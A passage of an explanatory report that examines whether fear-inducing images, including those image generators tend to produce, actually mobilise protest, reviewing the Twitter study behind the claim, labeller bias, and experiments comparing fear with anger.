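# Fear-inducing images and political protest: testing the claim that they mobilise people, and what image generators could change

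## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Image generators are AI models that produce pictures from a written prompt. Researchers have begun to study the emotional tone of AI-generated images, meaning images that a generator made or substantially altered, and to compare it with the tone of the prompts. Political scientists have spent longer studying mobilisation, which is how people come to take part in political action such as protests and petitions, and they give emotions a large role in it. One warning about AI is that if frightening images make people more likely to protest, and if generators produce frightening images even when nobody asks for them, then popular software could unsettle politics without anyone intending it.

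The warning comes from Maneet Mehta, who was a high-school student in Maryland when the work appeared, and Cody Buntain, an information scientist at the University of Maryland. They compared the emotions in prompts with those in the images generated from them and concluded that the images lean towards fear. In the discussion section of their paper, they cited earlier research by the political scientists Andreu Casas and Nora Webb Williams as showing that negative imagery matters for political mobilisation and instability. They wrote that people who saw negative pictures, especially frightening ones, had an "increased likelihood to protest".

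The claim appears in one sentence with one citation, and Mehta and Buntain did not test it themselves. In Maryland Today's *How Images Reflect AI's Dark 'Spiral'*, a university news article, Buntain also described an "unvirtuous cycle" in which negative pictures draw more reactions on social media, developers train generators on social media, and the generators' output goes back online to draw more reactions. He feared that this would worsen polarisation and make elections more contentious, but the article does not mention protest.

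For the sentence about protest to hold for image generators, six things have to be true:

1. A generator makes more fearful images than people would otherwise have used.
2. People see those images.
3. The viewers feel fear.
4. Fear raises their willingness to act.
5. Their willingness becomes turnout.
6. The turnout becomes political instability.

An invented example shows how easily one step in the claim can hold while the next fails. Someone writing a post about a march asks a generator for "police at an evening protest" and gets a line of armoured officers coming out of smoke with batons raised. The picture is more frightening than the prompt required, but this matters very little if only forty people see it. If half a million see it, some feel afraid, others are furious with the officers, and a few who dislike the marchers feel reassured. One frightened viewer who supports the cause shares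 the picture with a warning to her friends, then decides to stay at home. Another tells a survey that he will very likely join the next march, but has to work that day. Several thousand people do march, listen to the speeches and go home. Even if the picture brought some of them out, no instability followed.

The woman who stayed at home is a bigger problem for the claim than the man who had to work, because her fear made the march smaller, while his had no effect on its size. Fear can therefore reduce turnout as well as fail to increase it. A bigger crowd would not be enough to confirm the claim either, since the furious viewers might account for the whole increase.

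### Four outcomes that share a name

Researchers use "mobilisation" for quite different things, and a result about one of them is not a result about the others.

Willingness to act is how ready people say they are, in a survey, to protest, sign petitions, donate or otherwise take part. The questions are usually simple. *'This will bring shame on our nation'*, a study of group emotions, had participants rate from 1 to 7 how much they would like to join a demonstration against Britain bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. *Motivations to engage in collective action* used a list of ten ways to support Ukrainian refugees, from posting on social media to offering a spare room. The researchers asked separately which of these people had already done, and ended with a link to a donation page, which few participants clicked.

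Stated intentions are a limited guide to behaviour. In *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) cite meta-analyses (studies that pool many earlier ones) in which intentions account for only about 18 to 28% of the variation in what people do. They also cite a survey of almost 16,000 young people, 52% of whom said they would take part in protests. From their own experience of protests, they estimate that actual attendance is at least a thousand times lower. That estimate isn't based on a count, but it would have to be very far off for the gap to disappear.

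Dablander and colleagues' other argument matters more for the claim about images. Even if people who say they will march generally do, it would not follow that a picture which raises stated willingness also raises attendance. Marching takes an afternoon and sometimes carries a risk of arrest, while ticking a box takes almost no effort, so a picture that changes someone's answer may be far too weak to get them to march. To infer an effect on attendance from an effect on stated willingness, researchers would have to show that the two effects go together, and they point out that nobody has.

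Online engagement means retweets, shares, likes and comments on a post. Mehta and Buntain cite *Images that Matter* (Casas and Webb Williams, 2019) for "likelihood to protest", but that study measured online engagement, as Casas and Webb Williams openly say. By that measure, the woman in the invented case would have counted as mobilised. They argue that a retweet, though it takes little effort, is a form of participation, because it can draw press and political attention to a movement and show organisers who their new supporters are. That is a fair reason to care about retweets, but it does not justify treating people who retweet as people who march.

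Turnout means either people physically present at a protest or riot, or the occurrence of one in a given place. ACLED (2023), an organisation that collects data on political violence and protest, records a demonstration whenever three or more people gather in public for a shared cause. Ten gatherings of five people therefore count as ten times as many events as one gathering of fifty thousand. This means the number of events can rise from one month to the next even when fewer people protest.

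Political instability covers riots, mass unrest, political violence and threats to a government's hold on power. It does not include peaceful protest, however large. ACLED similarly distinguishes protests, whose participants are not violent, from riots, in which demonstrators or mobs destroy property or attack people. A riot therefore counts as both turnout and instability. If a study counts riots and peaceful marches together, its results cannot show whether images increased instability or only raised turnout.

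Some measures of instability are hard to use in studies of images. The World Bank's political stability indicator measures perceptions of how likely instability or political violence is, according to the QoG data catalogue from the University of Gothenburg. Frightening pictures could in principle worsen those perceptions even if no unrest occurred. *An Avalanche of Images on Telegram Preceded Russia's Full-Scale Invasion of Ukraine* (2024) avoids a related problem by defining instability as one or more events that amount to a significant shock to the political system, or the threat of one, regardless of whether they appear on social media. If a flood of posts helped to qualify an event as instability, a finding that instability comes with floods of posts would merely reflect the definition.

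### The emotion in the picture and the emotion in the viewer

A fear-inducing image is one that makes viewers feel fear, whatever emotion it depicts. Evoked emotion is what a viewer feels on seeing an image, and depicted emotion is what the faces and bodies in it express. *Unlocking the Emotional World of Visual Media* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how the two can differ. An angry face signals that the person is about to approach, but it tends to make the viewer draw back. If visors hide the officers' faces in the invented police picture, software that reads expressions would find no emotion in them, but many viewers would still be afraid.

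The emotion an image evokes depends partly on the viewer. *EEmo-Logic* (2026), on the automatic assessment of evoked emotion, separates feelings that come directly from what is visible (posture, expression, colour) from those that come indirectly, through associations and past experience. Smoke and raised batons affect almost anyone directly, but a viewer who has been hit with a baton also reacts through the memory of it. Wang and colleagues trace this idea to the psychologist Magda Arnold, who held that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event, so that the same dive off a cliff can terrify one person and thrill another.

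*When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) found that the labels people chose for American images and Dutch texts also differed significantly with their gender and political identity. When a study reports that an image "evokes fear", it usually means that a particular panel of labellers, or software trained on such a panel's labels, attached that word to it, and the people deciding whether to march may see something else.

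The phrase "negative imagery" groups together fear, anger and sadness, which have different causes and prepare people for different things. *Effects of multiple discrete emotions on risk‑taking propensity* (Matsumoto and Wilson, 2022) describes fear as a response to threat that serves to avoid harm. It describes anger as a response to injustice, a broken norm or a blocked goal that prepares a person to fight, and sadness as a response to loss that serves to recover resources and call for help. *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) attributes the difference between fear and anger to certainty and control. Roughly, angry people feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it, while frightened people feel neither certain nor in control.

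Fear may not keep people from protesting, although these definitions might suggest that anger encourages protest and fear discourages it. Someone who fears losing a home or a right may see a march as the way to keep it. *Emotion and Politics* (Webster and Albertson, 2022) also describes the theory that anxiety, which political scientists often treat as closely related to fear, leads people to look for new information. Someone frightened by the police picture might search for news of the march and learn that it is safe, or that it is more dangerous than she thought.

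The emotions are also hard to separate in practice. When Matsumoto and Wilson showed people photographs chosen to provoke anger, the viewers' fear and sadness rose as well. Researchers who measure only fear can therefore attribute to it an effect that anger caused.

### Experiments, observational studies and effect sizes

In a randomised experiment, researchers use chance to decide what each participant sees. Matsumoto and Wilson randomly assigned students to one of six sets of six photographs. Five sets were meant to evoke anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness respectively, and the sixth was neutral. Each student looked at each picture in their set for ten seconds, wrote about what had produced a reaction, rated fifteen emotions, and then completed a questionnaire about taking risks. The viewing task was an emotion induction, a task or stimulus that researchers give to randomly chosen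 participants to make them feel a particular emotion.

Because the students were assigned to groups at random, the groups should differ on average only in the photographs they saw, so a later difference between them is evidence that the photographs caused it. However, the analysis kept only the 307 of 413 students who finished everything within an hour, and if one set of pictures drives more people away than another, the groups are no longer comparable. Pictures also differ in much besides the fear they provoke, so an experiment can show that a frightening image changed people's answers without showing that fear was the reason.

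An observational study records what happened without assigning who saw what. Casas and Webb Williams describe their own work this way and defend the choice on the grounds that experiments tend to use clean, simple images, while the political pictures that ordinary people post are messy and vary in many ways at once. Such a study can examine real pictures and real behaviour, but it lacks the random assignment that would separate an image's effect from other causes. The police picture might spread widely because it is frightening, because an account with two million followers posted it, or because the march was the biggest news of the day. Researchers can adjust statistically for the number of followers if they recorded it, but not for factors they never measured.

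Either kind of study should report an effect size, a number for how large a difference is. The commonest in psychology is *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose people who saw a frightening picture average 4.3 on a seven-point willingness scale, people who saw a dull one average 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then *d* is 0.3 / 1.5, or 0.2. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group would outscore one from the second about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the picture had no effect.

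Effect sizes also show how strongly an induction raised the intended emotion. In Matsumoto and Wilson's experiment, the anger photographs raised anger by a *d* of 0.90, while the fear photographs raised fear by 0.48. If the researchers had also compared willingness to protest, anger could have had the larger effect simply because it was induced more strongly.

Effect size differs from statistical significance, which means only that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large. With a hundred thousand tweets, even a trivial difference can easily be statistically significant. No formula converts a *d* of 0.2 on a willingness scale into a number of marchers, let alone a probability of riots.

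### The order of the checks

This report starts with the Twitter study because Mehta and Buntain's sentence rests on it. It then examines the middle of the causal chain, where fear is supposed to make people readier to act. That part compares fear with anger, then covers fear in places where protesters risk prison or worse, and then experiments that use images and measure willingness to act. Evidence about turnout and unrest follows. What image generators produce is the start of the chain, but the report covers it after this evidence because a generator's tendency to produce frightening images would do little to increase protest if frightened people stayed at home. The last two topics are the record of AI-generated images in recent elections and unrest, and whether even a very small effect per viewer might add up across a large audience.

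## The Twitter study behind the claim

Casas and Webb Williams wanted to know why some protest pictures spread online. The American civil rights movement and the Arab Spring both became known for powerful images, but a researcher who looks only at famous cases cannot tell how they differ from the many that nobody noticed. So Casas and Webb Williams picked a protest before it had taken off and collected the pictures people posted about it, popular or not.

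The researchers studied ShutdownA14, a protest held on 14 April 2015 as part of Black Lives Matter, an American movement against police violence and racial discrimination. From 13 to 20 April, they gathered about 150,000 tweets containing related keywords and hashtags, along with roughly 9,500 images that people then labelled by hand.

The researchers measured two kinds of online engagement. Attention is the amount of public discussion about the movement, and diffusion is the spread of online support to new people. If the same few hundred activists retweet a picture every day, attention rises but diffusion doesn't. If forty people who have never mentioned the movement each retweet it once, attention rises only slightly, but support has spread to forty new people whom organisers might recruit.

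Casas and Webb Williams theorised that pictures produce stronger emotional reactions than text and that some of those emotions make people more willing to take part. They predicted that images evoking enthusiasm, anger or fear would spread further, and that sad images would spread less. They report that images in general were associated with more online participation, as were enthusiasm and fear. They do not list anger among the emotions for which their predictions were supported.

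Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, reran the analysis of retweets on their data. She describes the same pattern for enthusiasm and fear, and adds that sadder pictures got fewer retweets. The method was negative binomial regression, which suits counts where most items score near zero and a few score enormously. In simplified form, the model for fear looks like this:

log(expected retweets) = *a* + *b* × fear + *c* × log(followers) + *d* × log(friends) + *e* × log(previous tweets) + time period

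"Friends" are the accounts that a user follows. The key number, *b*, shows how expected retweets change with each extra point of fear on a scale from 0 to 10, with the other items held constant. If *b* were 0.05, a made-up value, each extra point would multiply expected retweets by about 1.05, and a picture scoring 10 would get about 65% more than one scoring 0. For someone whose pictures usually get four retweets, that would mean six or seven.

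The controls adjust for the effects of large accounts and busy news days. Casas and Webb Williams also found that their results held when they controlled for other theories of why images mobilise people and for things that often appear in the pictures. If people share pictures of police because they are news, and police are also frightening, leaving police out of the model would make fear appear to be the reason for the sharing.

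Still, the number of followers does not show who they are. An account whose 5,000 followers all support a march will get more retweets than one whose 5,000 followers follow it for football. If the first account also tends to post frightening pictures, fear will look more effective than it is. A caption can have the same effect, since people respond to the words as well as the picture. The safer conclusion is that fearful pictures got more retweets, not that fear caused them.

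ShutdownA14 happened on the second of the eight days. Pictures retweeted on the last six days could not have brought anyone to it, though they might have helped a later protest.

### How the finding changed in the citation

Mehta and Buntain (2024) mention the study twice in *Generating Fearful Images*. Their review of earlier research describes it fairly accurately, referring to "online audiences" and naming enthusiasm and fear, along with pictures of friends. It also describes those audiences as mobilised "to engage in protest", which a reader could easily take to mean marching, though it does at least specify that the audiences are online.

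The discussion section, where the warning about protest appears, drops that word and turns a count of retweets into a likelihood of protesting. The abstract by Casas and Webb Williams ends with the argument that images "increase the likelihood of a protest to spread online". That sentence is about images of every kind, and about a protest's spread on Twitter. Mehta and Buntain may have had it in mind when they wrote of an increased likelihood to protest. If so, they left out "to spread online", which changed a claim about how protests spread on Twitter into one about whether people protest.

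The discussion also changes which emotions matter. It attributes the effect to negative imagery, with fear as the strongest case. But sadness is also negative, and sad pictures got fewer retweets. Anger is negative too, but it is not among the emotions with supported effects. The discussion leaves out enthusiasm, a positive emotion that did go with wider spread. Someone who read only that section would conclude that grim pictures mobilise people and cheerful ones don't, which is not what Casas and Webb Williams found.

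Leaving out enthusiasm is a serious omission when the claim is applied to image generators. Mehta and Buntain report that the prompts in their data mainly expressed excitement, while the resulting images over-represented fear. If a generator turns an excited prompt about a march into a frightening image, it replaces one emotion associated with more retweets with another. Whether the post then spreads further depends on which emotion has the stronger effect, and it could well spread less. Showing that a bias towards fear increases sharing would require comparing the fearful picture with the one it replaced. Comparing it with a dull picture, or with no picture, would not be enough.

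The word "exposure" is also questionable, because Casas and Webb Williams counted what happened to tweets. They did not follow individual viewers and compare those who saw frightening pictures with those who didn't. A tweet can get more retweets because a larger share of its viewers passed it on or because more people saw it. The first is much closer to what "mobilised" suggests.

Casas and Webb Williams did not study political instability as an outcome, although the discussion also mentions it. They did not count the people at ShutdownA14 either.

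The original paper makes the mistake easy because it calls retweeting "mobilization". It also cites a study of Black Lives Matter on Twitter, *Social Media Participation in an Activist Movement for Racial Equality* (De Choudhury, Jhaver and colleagues, 2016), to support the idea that online activity can raise turnout. So someone could still try to defend the claim by arguing that frightening pictures lead to retweets, which then lead more people to march.

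A link between Twitter activity and turnout is not enough to support that argument, because a police killing can increase both even if no tweet persuades anyone to march. The argument also depends on the extra retweets that come from fear having the same effect as other retweets. Retweets of "join us at noon" and "look what they did to people at noon" each add one to the count, but they are unlikely to have the same effect on who turns up the next day.

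### Who decided which pictures were frightening

The study's measure of fear also has problems. Labellers scored each picture from 0 to 10 on five emotions. According to Sirotkina, five people labelled each of the roughly 950 most-retweeted pictures: two undergraduate research assistants and three workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Casas and Webb Williams averaged the five labellers' scores. Each of the other 8,509 pictures was labelled by one Mechanical Turk worker, from a pool of 1,259 who could each label up to 100 pictures.

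For nine pictures in ten, "evokes fear" means that one paid rater gave the picture a high score. People differ in how easily they scare, so many of these scores must be well off what a larger group would have given. If the errors are random, they will usually make a real association look weaker, so the true link between fear and retweets might be stronger than the study found. The errors might also have hidden a link between anger and retweets, so the study's lack of support for one is weak evidence that angry pictures don't spread.

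The undergraduates create a different problem, because they scored only pictures that had already proved popular.

If the undergraduates scored fear one point higher on average than the Mechanical Turk workers did, the average scores for popular pictures would rise by 0.4 points, because undergraduates gave two of the five scores. Fear would then appear to be linked to retweets even if it had no effect on them. If the undergraduates scored fear lower, the study would understate the link. There is no evidence that either happened. Researchers could check by rerunning the analysis with one randomly chosen Mechanical Turk score for every picture.

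Researchers usually test labels by measuring how often labellers agree, which is impossible with only one label per picture. In *Labeler Characteristics Bias*, their plan for a later study, Casas and Williams (2022) note that people in their field tend to move on once agreement is satisfactory. But even when labellers agree, their gender and ideology may push the scores in one direction. If five left-wing students all find a line of riot police terrifying, they agree perfectly, but a retired police officer may feel safe looking at the same picture.

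Casas, Webb Williams and several colleagues later found such differences in *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue*. According to Sirotkina's summary, regression results about protest mobilisation changed depending on whether the labels came from Democrats or Republicans, and from men or women. This is more troubling for protest research than the differences themselves, because researchers could get a different answer about which emotions mobilise people just by changing who labels the same pictures.

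*When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* considers three remedies: adjusting labels for the labeller's identity, weighting them to match a target population, and modelling each subgroup separately. Weighting is difficult for ShutdownA14 because the target population would be the people who saw those tweets in April 2015. They were surely younger and more political than Americans in general, and nobody has a full record of who they were. Modelling subgroups avoids that problem, and Sirotkina's reanalysis comes closest to that approach.

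### The audience that a picture favours

Sirotkina built a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to predict which groups of people would rate a political picture more favourably. She trained it on about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 pictures by 5,575 American adults, collected in four surveys between 2022 and 2025. About 65 people rated a typical picture on a seven-point scale, while most ShutdownA14 pictures had only one labeller.

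The classifier uses only the picture to predict whether two groups would rate it similarly or one would rate it substantially higher. Sirotkina tested 112 pairs of groups. For Democratic women and Republican men, the classifier was right about 79.4% of the time on one class of pictures and 75.5% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Party matters far more than gender to how people judge these pictures. With gender alone, the classifier reached only 62% on the harder class, even after Sirotkina extended the model.

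She then ran the classifier on 8,013 pictures from the Twitter study and added its predictions to the regression:

log(expected retweets) = *a* + *b* × fear + *f* × audience + *g* × (fear × audience) + controls

Here "audience" runs from 0, for a picture that Democratic women would favour, to 1, for one that Republican men would favour. The effect of a point of fear is now *b* + *g* × audience. With invented values of 0.02 for *b* and 0.06 for *g*, increasing the fear score from 0 to 10 would raise retweets by about 22% for a picture that Democratic women favour and by about 123% for one that Republican men favour. The original model would have given a single estimate between the two, which would have fitted neither kind of picture well.

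Sirotkina found a difference in that direction. Fear and disgust went with a larger rise in retweets for pictures that Republican men would favour, while enthusiasm had a larger effect on pictures that Democratic women would favour. Sadness reduced retweets mainly for pictures that Republican men would favour. When she compared Hispanic Democrats with non-Hispanic Republicans, the pattern was similar but less certain. She plots these results on a chart without giving coefficients, so readers can see the direction of the difference but not its exact size.

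Another of her tests suggests what kind of picture from a Black Lives Matter protest might appeal to Republican men. In a separate collection of 2,343 protest pictures, those that the classifier predicted Republicans would favour tended to have higher violence ratings from labellers, with a correlation of 0.418 (on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Pictures showing fire or police also tended to have higher violence ratings, while those showing protest signs tended to have lower ones. The frightening pictures that spread furthest in April 2015 may therefore have been pictures of disorder.

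People who disliked the protest had good reason to share such pictures. Sirotkina's interpretation is that enthusiasm mobilises sympathetic audiences, while fear and disgust increase engagement with threatening content about the other side. If she is right, some of the retweets that the original study counted as mobilisation came from opponents warning each other about the marchers. That would weaken the claim that frightening images mobilise people to protest, because these opponents would not have joined. They might have called for more police or turned up to oppose the march, and a model of retweets would not distinguish them from supporters.

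This is a plausible reading rather than an established one, since the classifier sorts pictures and says nothing about who retweeted them. There are other reasons for caution:

- The classifier learned from pictures about immigration, guns, LGBT rights, abortion and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Sirotkina had a second collection that included racial justice, but a simple program could tell the two collections apart about 97% of the time, so she left it out of the main classifier. Pictures from ShutdownA14 might look just as unfamiliar to it.
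- The fear scores are still the old ones, mostly from one worker per picture. Better information about audiences does nothing to repair them.
- Sirotkina notes elsewhere in the paper that detecting an interaction, meaning an effect that depends on something else, takes roughly sixteen times as much data as detecting a simple effect. Fear that works differently for different audiences is an interaction.

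She does report that the emotional effects depend on the favoured group across many other pairs. But the pairs overlap, so these results are not independent confirmation. A Democratic woman with a degree belongs to several of the groups, and most of the comparisons are versions of Democrats against Republicans.

Even so, the reanalysis makes the original average a poor basis for predicting what frightening pictures do in general, because the effect of fear depended on the audience within one protest in one country.

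### Whether pictures help at every stage of a protest

The finding that images of any kind increase engagement has stronger support. Lu and Peng (2024), two communication researchers, analysed about ten million tweets from Black Lives Matter, Stop Asian Hate and the Women's March, and found that posts with images or videos generally drew more engagement than posts with text alone. Their dataset is much larger than one week of tweets about one protest, and it covers movements with different causes and supporters.

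Lu and Peng measured engagement by adding up a post's likes, comments and retweets and dividing the total by the account's number of followers. A post with 50 reactions from an account with 1,000 followers scores 0.05, and an account with two million followers would need 100,000 reactions to match it. This stops celebrities from dominating the results, but it can give a huge score to an obscure account that has one popular post. Casas and Webb Williams instead used the raw number of retweets and adjusted for followers in their regression. Posts with images did better under both methods, which makes it less likely that the advantage comes from how either team handled large accounts.

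The advantage was generally largest in what Lu and Peng call the ignition phase of a protest, and smaller before and after. An estimate from the days around a protest, such as the one for ShutdownA14, could be too high for an ordinary week. The pattern also suggests that posting many striking AI-generated pictures in a quiet month would raise engagement less than posting the same pictures once a protest is growing. But by then people have other reasons to pay attention, so it is harder to tell how much the pictures added.

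Engagement also varied with the kind of picture. Lu and Peng used software to group millions of visuals into four categories: protest photos with crowds, photos of people without a protest crowd, photos without people, and visuals that aren't photographs, such as drawings or text on a coloured background. The effects of these categories differed between movements, so a type of picture that did well for one cause did not necessarily do well for another.

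These categories describe what a picture contains, and a picture in any of them could frighten people. A crowd can look joyful or menacing, and a drawing can be more frightening than a photograph. The ten million tweets are good evidence that pictures help protests get noticed online, but they don't show whether frightening pictures help more than others.

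## Fear compared with anger as a motive for political action

Retweet counts don't show whether frightened people become more willing to act. Political psychologists have two theories about this for settings where taking part in politics is fairly safe, such as an American election campaign. The theories differ on the effect of fear, but under both, anger should push people towards action, so an experiment showing that it does can't settle which theory is right.

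### Two theories about frightened people

Affective intelligence theory grew out of work that the political scientists George Marcus and Michael MacKuen published in 1993. Phillips and Plutzer (2023) explain the theory in *Reassessing the Effects of Emotions on Turnout*, which is about voting rather than protest. According to the theory, enthusiasm and anger strengthen people's motivation to follow their habits. Fear activates a separate system that detects threats, interrupts those habits and prompts people to look for information.

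In this theory, the effect of fear on protest depends on which habit it interrupts. Someone who joins every march may decide to miss the next one, while someone who has never marched may go for the first time. The theory therefore does not predict whether fear generally makes people more willing to act. However, Brader (2005) found that fear cues in campaign advertisements stimulated vigilance, while enthusiasm cues motivated participation.

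Cognitive appraisal theory links emotions to how people judge a situation. It associates anger with blaming someone, feeling certain about what is happening and believing one can affect the outcome, which together give people a reason to confront those responsible. Frightened people are unsure what will happen or how to stop it, so they have a reason to keep away. The theory therefore predicts that fear reduces participation, especially when taking part is difficult or risky.

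Experiments in the years after the 11 September 2001 attacks fit that account. In Webster and Albertson's summary, angry people were more optimistic about preventing another attack and more supportive of vengeful policies, while frightened people were less optimistic and favoured precautions. These are opinions about defence policy, so they show that the two emotions change people's judgements, but not that either leads people to protest.

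### Moral shocks

The sociologist James Jasper uses the term "moral shock" for an unexpected event or piece of information that outrages people so much that they become inclined to act politically, even if they know nobody in a movement. A photograph of a wounded child can have this effect. According to Jasper, though, many people resign themselves to such shocks. Activists try to prevent that by turning general dread and anger into indignation at somebody in particular.

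The same picture can produce fear or anger because it usually contains grounds for both. The invented police picture shows a threat (the batons) and people who may be doing wrong (the officers). A viewer who thinks "that could be me" will probably feel afraid, one who thinks "who gave that order?" will probably feel angry, and plenty of people will think both. According to a summary published by Heterodox Academy, Marcus and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers were wrong to assume that a threat triggers only fear, since people often feel several emotions at once.

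Captions can also affect whether an image makes people afraid or angry. "Police attack families at Saturday's march" identifies a culprit and victims, while "Violence feared at Saturday's march" mentions a danger but nobody responsible for it. An image generator supplies only the picture, and the person who posts it usually writes the caption, so a frightening AI-generated image could make viewers mostly angry.

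### Experiments that induced anger and fear

Researchers who think anger is the stronger motive often cite *Election Night's Alright for Fighting* (2011), by the political scientist Nicholas Valentino and colleagues. Drawing on both theories, Valentino's team predicted that anger would mobilise people more than anxiety or enthusiasm would. *Anger motivates people to vote, study shows* (2011), a University of Michigan news release, describes how they tested this. Participants recalled and wrote about something in the last presidential campaign that had made them angry, anxious or enthusiastic, depending on their group. They then answered questions about wearing a campaign button, volunteering, attending a rally, talking to others and donating money.

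Anger raised willingness to take each of the five actions by nearly a third, while anxiety and enthusiasm did not raise it. The release omits the baseline for that increase and the number of people in the study, so the effect is hard to compare with those in other studies. If 30% of a comparison group would attend a rally, a relative increase of a third would make it 40%. The researchers recorded willingness to act shortly after the writing task. Despite the headline, none of the five actions was voting, and the closest to protest was attending a rally.

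Valentino and colleagues also used a survey from the 2008 campaign, in which people rated twelve emotions about how things were going in the country. Anger was strongly related to participation. In data on elections from 1980 to 2004, anger went with both easy actions, such as wearing a button, and demanding ones, such as working for a campaign, especially among people with more skills and resources. Phillips and Plutzer cite the same article as evidence that fear, too, goes with some of the less demanding kinds of participation.

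They also cite a 2009 study by Valentino and others, which linked anger to higher participation, when they describe a problem with surveys of this kind. People who vote may feel more involved in political conflict afterwards and so become angrier. If that happens, a survey will find that angry people participate more even if anger had no effect on their decision to vote. The writing experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose at random who wrote about anger.

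*Emotions, Campaigns, and Political Participation* (2012), by the political scientist Christopher Weber, also found that anger increased people's intentions to take part. Weber studied anger, sadness, fear and enthusiasm in two experiments, one on how people respond emotionally to campaign messages and the other on whether emotions affect participation. He found the same result for anger in records of the advertisements that campaigns ran, which helps to show that the effect isn't peculiar to the experiment. But campaigns choose where to advertise, so differences between places could have other causes.

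Political scientists Susan Stokes and S. Erdem Aytaç got a different result for fear, which they described in July 2016 on Good Authority, a political science site for the public. In an online survey of Americans, they randomly assigned people to one of several fear prompts or to none. Some prompts were expert warnings, for example that antibiotics are losing their effectiveness or that someone is likely to detonate a nuclear weapon. Others asked people to think of something frightening in the news or the presidential campaign.

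Every group that received a fear prompt reported more willingness to take part in political action than the group that received none. The actions included voting, giving money, volunteering and attending a rally. People who wrote about something frightening in the campaign reported the most fear and the greatest willingness to vote. Stokes and Aytaç give no sample size or effect size in the article, so the increase could be large or very small.

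Writing about the campaign could by itself make people more interested in it, but this doesn't explain the effect of the antibiotics prompt, which had nothing to do with the campaign. Anger is harder to rule out. When people could choose their own subject, they most often mentioned terrorism, racial tensions and violence by and against the police, all of which are difficult to write about without blaming someone. The experiment is good evidence that frightening people doesn't always put them off politics, but it doesn't show that fear works as well as anger, because the published comparison has no anger group.

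### Worry and recorded votes

All three experiments relied on what people said they would do. Phillips and Plutzer instead checked what people did, although they studied voting rather than protest. They combined four surveys of 1,000 Americans each, carried out between August 2017 and September 2018. Respondents named something that made them proud, angry, hopeful or worried and rated how strongly they felt it. Phillips and Plutzer then looked for the respondents in voter files, which record who voted, and found 2,393 of them.

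Their main model covers 2,027 people and uses logistic regression, a method for outcomes that either happen or don't. With each emotion on a scale from 0 to 1, it is roughly:

log(odds of voting in 2018) = *a* + 0.49 × anger + 0.75 × worry + 0.43 × enthusiasm + 3.32 × voted in 2016 + controls

Going from no worry to extreme worry multiplies the odds of voting (the chance of voting divided by the chance of not voting) by about 2.1, and the same change in anger multiplies them by about 1.6. Having voted in 2016 multiplies them by about 28, so habit matters far more than any emotion. Worry's effect was statistically significant and anger's was not, which counts against the view that only anger mobilises voters. But the difference between the two effects could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that worry mobilises voters more than anger does.

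Phillips and Plutzer found a likely reason for the disagreement with earlier work. The effects of anger and enthusiasm were two to three times as large when they used people's own reports of whether they had voted. They then looked at 276 people whose records showed no vote in 2018. Among those who hadn't voted in 2016 either, the predicted chance of falsely claiming to have voted rose from 23% at a middling level of anger to 36% at the maximum. For worry it rose from 26% to 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. So angry people may seem more politically active in surveys partly because they are more willing to say they took part. Stated intentions could have the same weakness, which would affect the experiments by Valentino and by Weber.

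The object of the emotion also seemed to matter. Half the participants were asked what made them angry or proud about American politics, and the other half were asked the same about the news. In the politics group, moving from a middling to the maximum level of either anger or worry raised the predicted chance of voting by seven percentage points, from 12% to 19% among people who hadn't voted in 2016 and from 81% to 88% among those who had. In the news group, anger made almost no difference and worry added two to four points. Phillips and Plutzer give the example of a news story about an alligator eating a small child, which might make people angry without giving them any reason to vote. However, direct tests of the difference between the two groups were inconclusive, so the pattern is plausible but still needs to be tested in a larger sample.

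These results are not evidence that worry makes people protest. The researchers didn't assign anyone to feel worried, and people who follow politics closely may both worry more and vote more. Voting and protest also differ in timing. People had weeks or months between the survey and the election to look for information, as frightened people do according to affective intelligence theory. A protest after a police shooting may begin the same evening, so an emotion that prompts immediate action could matter more.

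### Anger in posts and videos

The most detailed recent comparison of fear and anger is *Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine and colleagues, 2025), by four economists including Stefanie Stantcheva of Harvard. The July draft, which they label incomplete, draws on a study of social media posts and two experiments with videos.

To sort the posts by emotion, the researchers had a language model label a sample of tweets and speech passages, then trained a classifier on those labels to sort the rest. Among about 395,000 tweets from the official accounts of the two main American parties, those expressing anger got on average 37% more retweets than those with no emotion, after adjusting for account, month and topic.

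This result also concerns online engagement, but it points to a different emotion from the Twitter study of ShutdownA14, in which fear was associated with more retweets and anger had no supported effect. The results need not conflict, because Algan and colleagues measured the emotion that a party expressed in words, while the earlier study measured the emotion that a picture evoked in a labeller. A party's angry post about crime can leave its followers mainly frightened. Fear was also rare in the text of tweets, and was the main emotion in less than 2% of posts about policy by ordinary users of either party. In 3.7 million tweets about climate change, anger doubled between 2013 and 2023 while fear hardly changed.

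About 3,500 Americans took part in the first experiment, in the days before the November 2024 presidential election. Some watched two one-minute videos about a deadly Californian wildfire that the power company PG&E had caused by neglecting old equipment. Others watched peaceful landscapes or no video. The wildfire group also answered questions such as what made them "really angry and revolted" about trade with countries such as China. Their anger and outrage rose more than their fear and sadness did. They became more supportive of trade protection, immigration restrictions and redistribution from rich to poor, but their attitudes did not become more populist.

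That experiment couldn't separate anger from fear, so the researchers ran a second one on climate change in November and December 2024. The draft gives two different sample sizes for it, 6,366 and 5,390. One group saw the videos about PG&E, which blamed the company's negligence and the government's leniency. Another saw a woman trapped in her car in a forest fire, and firefighters talking to a woman trapped in her burning home, with nobody to blame. A third group watched the landscapes, and a fourth saw no video. As intended, the PG&E videos mainly raised anger, and the videos of trapped women mainly raised fear.

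The anger videos had a statistically significant effect on all four sets of answers: beliefs about climate change, support for climate policies, support for redistributive climate policies, and willingness to change one's own behaviour, for instance by eating less meat or flying less. The fear videos had no significant effect on any of them.

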